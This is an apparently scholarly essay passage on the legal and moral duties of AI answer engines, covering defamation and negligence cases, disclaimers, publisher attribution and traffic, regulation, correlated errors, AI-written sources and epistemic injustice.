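*Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, defines "careless speech" as responses that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. This definition avoids the question of what a model cares about. It covers hallucinations and bad citations, and can cover one-sided answers. It fits irrelevant answers less well, since every claim in them may be accurate.

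Wachter and colleagues are mainly concerned with how small errors accumulate and degrade shared knowledge, but their proposal would also protect individual users. They find that EU law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply to particular sectors, and propose a wider duty for companies that provide language models. They draw on the duties of scientists, teachers and librarians, and on a German case in which Google was liable for a defamatory autocomplete suggestion.

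*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), by contrast, argues that no new rights, categories or legislation are necessary, at least for defamation, because a mistake counts the same whether it comes from a human slip or from the careless operation or design of a machine under someone's control. This is persuasive for people whom a model defames, but it does little for the traveller, who lost money and whose reputation was not harmed.

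One difficulty with a duty to tell the truth is that somebody has to decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues suggest open, democratic processes, but it is hard to see how these would settle millions of claims about refunds, medicines and films. A duty of care over the procedure avoids most of this problem, because a regulator could check whether a company compares answers with their sources without deciding whether every source is right.

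### Search as a way of learning

Chirag Shah and Emily Bender think users can want more than a correct answer, which the accounts so far treat as sufficient. Their 2022 paper *Situating Search* responded to a proposal by Google researchers to replace the usual index and list of links with a language model that answers like an expert. Shah and Bender argue that people search for many reasons, including to learn about a subject, explore it and work out what they want to ask. Comparing sources is part of how they do this. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems* (2024), they argue for tools that support these activities and leave people free to choose among sources.

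On this view, the company can let the traveller down even when its answer is right. Seeing Northline's rules beside the forum post would show the traveller that people are confused about the threshold and give them some practice in deciding which page to believe. They miss both if they read only "A full refund, unless you have a season ticket".

Some experimental evidence supports this. A 2025 study by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who learned about a topic from AI summaries later wrote sparser and less original advice about it than people who had used web links, even when both had seen the same core facts. Some evidence against it comes from the study of political knowledge that found people learned as much from a chatbot as from searching, although that study measured what people knew and not what they could do with it.

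Ryen White takes a more favourable view in *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (2024). White notes that millions of people struggle with search engines every day, often because their tasks are complex, and argues that AI assistants can help them. People who give up after ten confusing links learn little from comparing sources.

Most travellers probably want their money and don't want to get better at evaluating railway websites. Denying them an answer in order to educate them would be paternalistic. But Shah and Bender's argument does support giving them easy access to the sources, including any rejected when the answer was written. If the links lead only to pages that agree with the answer, the user has little to compare.

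### People and search engines make mistakes too

One objection to the main argument is that newspapers, doctors and search engines also get things wrong, sometimes more often than chatbots do. This is a good argument against banning answer engines, but it doesn't excuse their makers from taking care. A doctor who makes fewer mistakes than other doctors still has to read the patient's notes. If the system had the season-ticket exclusion in its prompt and left it out of the answer, it hardly matters that a search engine might have put the forum post first.

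Comparisons are still useful for deciding how much care is reasonable, since it would be unfair to demand accuracy that no source achieves. But the comparison with search engines has limits. German courts don't expect a search engine to check pages in advance, because it has no contact with their authors and people couldn't use the internet without it. The Munich judges declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews, since people can already navigate the web with ordinary links.

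Even when an answer engine's benefits outweigh its errors, the errors can still be worth fixing. Suppose it saves each of a million travellers ten minutes, but costs 1,000 of them a £50 refund because it leaves out the deadline. That is about 167,000 hours saved for £50,000 lost. The tool is clearly worth having, but a better version is usually possible. If including the deadline took each reader two seconds and saved most of those refunds, the travellers would still keep nearly all of the time they saved.

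The benefits matter when a precaution would destroy them, as refusing every question about refunds would. Courts have considered versions of this argument in cases against both OpenAI and Google. It succeeded for OpenAI in *Walters*, where the judge thought that under the plaintiff's theory a developer couldn't operate a model like ChatGPT without being liable for any mistake, however careful the developer was. In Munich, Google said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that it hadn't supported this claim. Part of the difference is the remedy. Paying damages for every error could ruin a developer, while the Munich publishers wanted Google to stop repeating particular statements about them.

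### Is a disclaimer enough?

A company could also deny the first premise by arguing that it never invited full reliance, because it told people that AI makes mistakes. Disclaimers between people can have this effect, as the bank's did in *Hedley Byrne*.

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win *Walters*. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely included an accusation of embezzlement against the radio host Mark Walters. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable user in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's law firm in the case, attributes this finding to the company's warnings and to the many red flags in that conversation.

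Riehl had unusually clear reasons to doubt the answer. He knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information. Within 90 minutes he knew that the claim was false. The court also found no negligence, and Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. So the case doesn't establish that a disclaimer would be enough with an ordinary reader who believed the answer. Goldman points out that if disclaimers alone could defeat such claims, there would be no point in bringing them. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) adds that as people come to trust these tools more, courts may find it harder to assume that users doubt the answers.

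The Munich ruling, which news outlets reported in June 2026, involved an ordinary Google search. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. In January, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes", described subscription traps and said the publisher was connected to other firms. The publisher swore that it had no connection with them, and Google offered no real evidence against this, so the court treated the connection as untrue. None of the pages the Overview linked to mentioned a connection, and the first was a law firm's warning that didn't refer to the publisher.

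Google argued that the overview's links showed users that the content came from other people, and that users knew they had to check it. The court rejected both arguments in its judgment of 28 May. It treated the text as Google's own statement because the overview had its own wording, structure and conclusions, some of which appeared on none of the linked pages. A speaker also generally remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. Under this rule, German courts can already hold a newspaper publisher liable for a front-page headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside gives a fuller account. The judges thought an overview was similar because it was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

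The ruling does not settle whether a prominent warning would have changed the result, because the overview itself carried none. A menu beside the overview opened a box with further information. The court's reasoning suggests that a warning would at least have to be where a hurried reader would see it.

The ruling also differs from the main argument in two ways. It protects the company that the overview described, not the person who searched. It also imposes liability without requiring fault, so the court could order Google to stop without deciding whether Google had taken reasonable care.

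The injunction covers most of the disputed statements, and each breach carries a fine of up to €250,000. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). A spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how overviews work in general (Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026)). Google also repeated in its statement that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

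Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite view of what users understand. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheaper imitations of its scents. In LG Berlin II (2026), the court held that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user recognises these answers as a new format for search results, so Google didn't have to distance itself from their content. The court also found that Google doesn't steer that content, because it depends on what other people have published.

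The two decisions are partly compatible. The Berlin court was applying trade-mark law, so it had to decide whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and nobody complained that the answers were false. In the Munich case, the disputed connection did not appear on any web page, so it couldn't have depended only on what other people had published. But the courts disagree about how people read overviews. The Berlin court is probably right that most users know the text summarises web pages. That doesn't mean they can tell when the summary has added something, and in experiments they seldom opened the links to check.

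In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability. The examples include a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and one from the higher regional court in Hamm based on unfair-competition law. The Berlin ruling, which is not among them, makes the trend less clear. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), Grünecker presents the Munich and Berlin decisions together as part of an emerging debate. The Federal Court of Justice may settle some of it, since the Hamm court has allowed an appeal. Interim cases like the one in Munich can't be appealed to that court.

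American law is also unsettled. In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026)). The ruling only requires the company to defend the case.

Leaving the law aside, a general disclaimer is a weak answer to the moral argument. If a company could write "I couldn't confirm whether this applies to season tickets" but writes only "AI can make mistakes", it leaves users to check the answer without telling them what needs checking.

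### Whose job is it to check?

Some adults clearly should check what they read, even without a disclaimer. A lawyer who files a brief has a duty to the court and the client, and can't hand that duty over to a search tool. A journalist like Riehl has a similar duty to readers.

For everyone else, it makes sense to ask who can prevent the harm with the least effort. If a million people each spend a minute checking an answer, that takes about 16,700 hours in total. The company already has the retrieved pages and can compare them with the answer automatically. It would have to repeat the check for every search because, as LG Berlin II notes, Google generates the text afresh each time, but a software check still takes far less effort than a minute of a person's time. Users are better placed to check facts about themselves, such as which ticket they hold, provided they can see from the answer that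 it matters.

Users also need a way to check answers. *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a report on an expert roundtable, records one participant's view that language models will do less damage as people come to understand their limits. The report gives two reasons to doubt this: people may not know they are dealing with a model, and models rarely gave sources. Answer engines that provide links have largely solved the second problem. But a link only lets users check an answer against what is on the page, so if the answer leaves out an exclusion that the page doesn't mention either, the link won't help them find it.

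In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered the user's responsibility to check a chatbot's answer. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read the page. The tribunal said that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another isn't, and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

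This is close to the Northline example, but the airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own rules to a paying customer. A general answer engine usually describes somebody else's rules, often to a user who has paid nothing. These differences weaken the legal case for a duty more than the moral case, because the traveller loses the same refund and has no more reason to doubt the answer.

A Florida pastor who used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, has also sued OpenAI. He alleges that its inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If the case reaches judgment, it could show more than the defamation cases do about what companies owe to the people who ask.

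### Who bears the cost

The same wrong answer harms some people much more than others. A frequent traveller who knows Northline's rules will know that "Refunds start at 120 minutes" is wrong, but a tourist will believe it. If users are responsible for checking answers, errors will mostly harm those who know least about the subject, who also have the most reason to ask.

Legal standards based on a typical reader can overlook the least informed ones. The Munich court asked how a reasonable average user would understand the overview, and the Berlin court considered a normally informed and reasonably attentive person. A company could meet either standard with an answer that misleads a fifth of its readers, if they are the least informed fifth. The Georgia court instead considered a reasonable user in Riehl's position. That counted against Walters because Riehl was an expert, but the same approach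 could protect a newcomer who had seen no warnings and had no reason to doubt the answer.

Checking an answer is also harder when the source is in a language the person can't read. A migrant who asks about Northline in Polish may get a fluent Polish answer with a link to a page in English. Without English, the migrant couldn't have read the rules themselves, so the answer is valuable, but they also can't tell whether it left out the season-ticket exclusion. The company could show a translation of the relevant passage beside the claim, though a translation by the same model might repeat the mistake.

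Illness can make a wrong answer more harmful and reduce a person's ability to check it. Someone who is frightened or in pain may not read to the end of an answer or open its links. A company can often tell from the question that the person is at risk. For example, most people who look up the normal range for a liver test probably have a result, so the company can expect many of them to be patients, although patients are a small share of its users. It seems reasonable to set the level of care by who is likely to ask the question, as a pharmacy labels a medicine for the people likely to take it.

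Courts alone are unlikely to correct these inequalities. The Munich claimants were businesses with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A traveller who loses a £50 refund will not sue, and may never learn that the answer was wrong. The people who have the most trouble noticing such losses are also the least likely to complain. Because the losses are small and scattered, a company can cause many of them without facing a claim.

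## What is owed to sources and to the public

People other than the traveller also have a stake in the answer. Whoever wrote the pages it draws on may have a claim to credit, money or a say in how a company uses them. Thousands of other passengers may ask the same question and get much the same reply, so one mistake can mislead many people. These concerns can conflict, because an author who withdraws a good page may leave everyone else with a worse answer.

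### Credit, payment and consent

A listing in a conventional search engine names the site, sends it visitors who may see an advertisement or subscribe, and appears only if the page's owner allows the search engine's crawler. Credit, payment and consent used to come together, and people still tend to demand all three at once. Commenting on the EBU audit of news answers, Barbara Massing, the head of the German broadcaster DW, warned that publishers can't keep producing good journalism without proper attribution, and called for creators to get a fair share of the returns.

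These three claims rest on different reasons, though, and each can exist without the others. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its text without asking or paying, provided they give credit. A ghostwriter agrees to the use and takes the money but gives up the credit. A reviewer who quotes a novel names the author but usually needs no permission and pays nothing.

An author deserves credit for finding something out, judging it or putting it well. Nobody needs a citation for the capital of France. But suppose a blogger spends a month measuring how long Northline takes to pay refunds. If an answer gives the result without naming the blogger, the blogger loses credit for that work, even if the blog loses no visitors.

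The claim to payment is harder to establish. Copyright generally protects the way an author expresses a fact, not the fact itself, so a paraphrase may take nothing the blogger owns. One argument for payment is that it is unfair for the company to profit from costly work without sharing the cost. Another is that the blogger may stop testing if it earns no money, which would also hurt the public. Neither argument gives Northline much of a claim, because it would publish its refund rules even if nobody paid for them.

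Anyone who puts a page on the open web consents to readers learning from it and repeating what they learn. It is much less clear that they also consent to a product answering those readers' questions before they reach the page.

Attributing a statement to a source that didn't make it is wrong, even if the source consented to the use of its material and was paid for it. An answer that begins "According to Northline, refunds start at 120 minutes" attributes a policy to the railway that it never stated. BBC research reported by Press Gazette found that distorted answers contribute to declining trust in news, so a publisher can lose its reputation for accuracy because of errors it didn't make.

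### Pages read but not cited

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, tried to measure missing credit in 13,929 answers collected in March and April 2025 from a public website where people compare models. For each answer, they calculated an "attribution gap", the number of relevant pages in the model's search log minus the number of those pages that the answer cited.

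| Models | Median pages visited | Median pages cited | Answers with no recorded visit | Answers with no citation | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 24% | 25% | 0.18 pages |
| Google's Gemini | 4 | 0 | 34% | 92% | 3.04 pages |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 10 | 5 | 2% | 11% | 3.12 pages |

The last column is a statistical estimate for a typical current-affairs question with five search results, half of Sonar's usual number. GPT-4o's tiny gap probably reflects what OpenAI disclosed rather than how fully the model credited its sources. About 7% of its citations led to pages missing from its log, which suggests the log left out some pages the model had read.

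Strauss and colleagues call the gap "ecosystem exploitation", which seems too strong because they had to assume that every page in a log was relevant. If Sonar opened ten pages on Northline's refunds and six repeated the railway's own terms, leaving out those six wronged nobody. Their comparison of models on identical questions is better evidence. For each extra page visited, the models added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations. Most of that variation was between versions from the same company, so how much credit a system gives is largely a design choice.

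The 92% figure for Gemini applies to answers from Google's interface for developers. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) instead used answers from the public websites, where Gemini cited an average of 7.3 pages per answer.

A citation also doesn't show how much a page contributed. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) scored the influence of each cited page, using measures such as how early and how often the answer cited it and how closely the answer's wording matched the page's. Perplexity cited about 16 pages per question, with an average influence of 0.06, while ChatGPT cited about seven, with an average of 0.27. The score is crude, since a careful paraphrase would lower it. But the results suggest a problem with paying publishers per citation, because a page that supplied the whole answer would earn the same as one the answer barely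 used.

### Lost visits

The best-known figures on clicks come from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

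These differences held after the researchers controlled for query wording and each person's habits. But the study can't show that overviews caused them, because Google may show overviews mostly for questions that need only a short answer. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some may not match what people saw in March.

A randomised experiment avoids both problems. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension, which hid AI Overviews from some of them for two weeks. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and searches that ended without any click rose by 34.5%. The loss came mainly from overviews at the top of the page. Publishers lost visits, but clicks on Google's advertisements did not change. Xu and colleagues found that well over half of the pages that overviews cite carry their own advertising.

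Google replies that the remaining visits are better because people who click after reading an overview are more interested in the page. Agarwal and Sen tested this by measuring how long people stayed on the page and how often they left immediately, and found no difference between the groups. Google also argues that overviews lead people to search more by making it easier, but people in the experiment who saw overviews didn't search more often or rate their searches as better.

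Some sites lose less. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly lived in places that did not yet have overviews. After the US launch in May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French. About 40% of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States, so if the whole loss came from them, their visits fell by roughly 12–14%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also describe another study, which found that overviews increased activity in Reddit communities, perhaps because overviews often link to Reddit.

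Publishers' losses are larger but harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. Google had not yet launched AI Overviews for most of that period, so they can't explain the whole fall in traffic.

Better attribution might not bring readers back to publishers' sites. The Association of Online Publishers, a trade body, reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026) that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking when they trust the source it cites. If so, citing a respected newspaper could reduce visits to its site and the money it earns from them.

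### Free to leave

Until 2026, a site could keep its pages out of AI Overviews only by giving up some or all of its ordinary search traffic. Google then added a setting that removes a site from its AI search features without affecting its ordinary ranking, and made it available to every site on 31 August. In *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, Liu (2026) examined who used it.

Outsiders can't see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their place in the ordinary results but stopped appearing as sources in overviews. The sites most likely to leave were those that already blocked AI companies' crawlers. A week after the change, overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 such sites. By mid-November there was no sign that many sites had left. Only one site's owner had publicly reported leaving, as part of a trial by a search consultancy.

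A publisher that stays in an overview may still object to it. Suppose ten blogs explain Northline's refunds and each gets 100 visits a week without an overview. The overview cuts this to 60 each, including three through its links. A blog that leaves loses those three visits and falls to 57, while the overview continues with the other nine. Each blog therefore does better by staying, although all ten would prefer to have no overview. Liu gives this as one possible reason for staying, along with waiting for better evidence and, for about a hundred invited publishers, reported payments from Google.

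A publisher that Google can't easily replace can now threaten to leave, which may win it a better deal even if it never does. The ten blogs can't make that threat credibly unless they act together. The right to refuse therefore mainly helps publishers that already have some power to negotiate payment.

### What regulators have secured

The UK has gone furthest. In June 2026 its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers stop their pages being used to train its generative AI models or write AI answers. Google may not lower a site's ordinary search ranking for opting out. The order, set out in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), also requires Google to give publishers figures on how users engage with their material, and to take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately. It covers answers shown to people in the UK. Most of it was due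 to take effect in early December 2026, and control over individual pages by March 2027.

Google argued that it already had good reason to credit its sources, and that a duty to cite everything that made a "significant contribution" could fill answers with dozens of irrelevant links. The CMA dropped that phrase. It also declined to require a complaints process for publishers whose work Google misattributes, reasoning that Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of the billions of sites in its index. A misquoted publisher can therefore only use a feedback button or withdraw the page. A duty to respond only to complaints about false attributions would have been much narrower, and would have covered the cases where publishers have the clearest grievance.

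The order does not require Google to pay publishers. The CMA expects the controls to help them negotiate, and says it may later consider measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google used publishers' content in AI Overviews without letting them refuse, and had not reached a decision by late 2026. It asked publishers for their views on Google's new opt-out setting, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups added a complaint in October. Fines can reach 10% of Google's global revenue (Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A separate EU ruling on Google Search under the Digital Markets Act did not deal with AI Overviews.

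Turkey has gone further on payment, at least on paper. An interim order there includes "value-based terms" for news publishers as well as the right to leave AI Overviews, according to Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*. In the United States, a court dismissed suits by the publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg, and both have appealed.

### Many people, one mistake

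The argument about shared knowledge starts from how errors spread. Suppose two passengers each ask a source that is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that both get a wrong answer is

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

Here e is the error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When e is 5%, both are wrong 0.25% of the time if they use unrelated sources (ρ = 0), about 2.6% of the time if ρ = 0.5, and 5% of the time if they receive the same answer (ρ = 1).

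The average number of misled people is the same in every case, but the chance of discovering the error differs. Passengers with unrelated sources will usually disagree when one of them is wrong, and can then look further. But two passengers who received the same wrong answer will agree, and each may take the other's agreement as confirmation.

Correlated errors also make the worst outcomes worse. If 1,000 voters look up a registration deadline in unrelated places that are each wrong 5% of the time, about 50 will get it wrong. If they all get one shared answer with the same error rate, there is a 95% chance that it misleads nobody and a 5% chance that it misleads all of them, which could decide a local election. Similarly, if every answer about Northline leaves out the complaints from season-ticket holders, people won't learn about them by discussing the policy with friends either.

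AI Overviews have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), so even a rare shared error could reach many people. But users don't always get the same errors. Full Fact found that chatbots can give different answers to the same question from one day to the next. Textbooks, news agencies and the top results in ordinary searches have also long spread the same errors to many people.

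A company can also fix a shared error in one place, which nobody can do with a rumour, but the fix doesn't reach people who read the earlier answer. Newspapers print corrections for this reason. An answer engine that keeps a record of its users' conversations could go further and notify the people it misled, at least about matters like medicines and voting deadlines.

### A narrow pool of news

Answers are more likely to share errors if they rely on the same few sources. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study of news answers from four AI tools by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. On average, 34% of each tool's journalism citations went to a single news brand. The BBC, Britain's most widely used news outlet, was entirely missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers.

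IPPR's *Revealed* attributes that absence partly to unclear rules about how AI companies may use journalism. More generally, Liu cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers several times as often as sites known for misinformation. Publishers are entitled to refuse, but the pages that remain available may be worse. A publisher that gets a fair price has less reason to withdraw, so even someone who doubts that publishers deserve payment has a reason to care about it.

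*The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reviews experiments in which people sought and read a narrower range of views when they used a model that "speaks with one voice" than when they used ordinary search results.

### AI-written pages as evidence

Answer engines increasingly find pages that other language models wrote. Suppose a model invents Northline's £20 voucher and a travel site publishes the text. If an answer engine later retrieves and cites that page, a citation checker would pass the claim because the page supports it. If three sites publish similar AI-written pages, they look like three independent sources but may all repeat one model's mistake.

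Allaham and Diakopoulos measured how often answer engines cite pages written by AI. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. The questions came from people's earlier conversations with AI tools, excluding those about places outside the United States. The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers ran the 19,154 pages whose text software could extract through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text.

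Pangram classified about 16% of the readable pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Percentages calculated from the published counts differ slightly for three of the four, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. The engines cited 28 pages from one site, Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and acknowledges that it isn't perfect.

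The true share could be higher than 16%. Pangram correctly classified 400 test texts, half written by people and half by AI, but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of all AI-written text and never flagged human writing, the true share would be about 23%.

However, the label "AI-written" covers very different uses of AI. Some of the flagged pages were in a US government library of medical papers, where a researcher may have used a chatbot only to improve the English. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 flagged pages and found none, so they couldn't confirm the labels that way. They also didn't check whether the pages were accurate, so the study shows that answer engines often cite text that a detector attributes to AI, but not how many errors that text contains.

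### Wider sources and better ones

Some evidence points the other way. Xu and colleagues found that the sites AI Overviews cite are more credible on average than those on the first page of results, and that nearly 30% of them don't appear on that page. Two of the three models in WILDSEEK drew on thousands of sites. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, the 25 most-cited sites received only 24% of citations, and government sites accounted for a third of those. Answer engines can evidently bring readers sources they would otherwise have missed.

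Citing a wider variety of sites, however, can also bring in more AI-written pages. In the same audit, only about 3% of the AI-written pages came from the 25 most-cited sites, and the rest came from sites that the engines cited less often. A system that stuck to well-known sites would avoid most AI-written pages, but it would also miss the small charity or local newspaper that has the only good page on a subject. *Does the Citation Matter?* also mentions a study in which overviews relied more on user-written material, such as anonymous posts, than ordinary results did.

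### Whose knowledge counts

Measures of credibility and variety don't show whose knowledge an answer leaves out. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts that a disadvantaged group needs to make sense of its experience. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who were harassed lacked a concept they needed to understand what was happening to them.

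Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed extend these ideas in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024), which describes four problems. Models can amplify prejudices in their training text, and people can deliberately use models to discredit others. Models can also misrepresent experiences that they describe fluently but don't understand, and can give some groups, such as speakers of less common languages, worse access to knowledge.

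This could happen in a search about Northline. The railway's website says that all its stations are accessible, but several wheelchair users have written on a forum that the lifts at two stations stop at nine in the evening. A system that always prefers official pages could send a wheelchair user to one of those stations after nine, when they couldn't get out. Preferring the official page was right for refunds, because Northline sets its own refund rules, but Northline isn't necessarily the most reliable source on whether its lifts are running.

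Fricker's account requires prejudice, and a rule that ranks official pages first may not involve any. But the people who lose credibility under such a rule will often be those whose problems official pages overlook. A company that knows this and keeps the rule for every kind of question bears some responsibility for that loss of credibility.

If the answer is only "the lifts stop at nine", it repeats what the wheelchair users know without crediting them. Readers can't ask them which lifts they meant, and Northline can dismiss the claim as a chatbot's mistake. A link to the forum would let readers ask, and would show Northline that its own passengers were contradicting it.

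Answer engines can also reduce such injustices. In NPR's test, the chatbot that explained a Turkish debunking in English gave its readers access to work they couldn't otherwise have read. A system could reduce the injustice to the wheelchair users by reporting both accounts: "Northline says all its stations are accessible, but passengers report that the lifts at two of them stop at nine."
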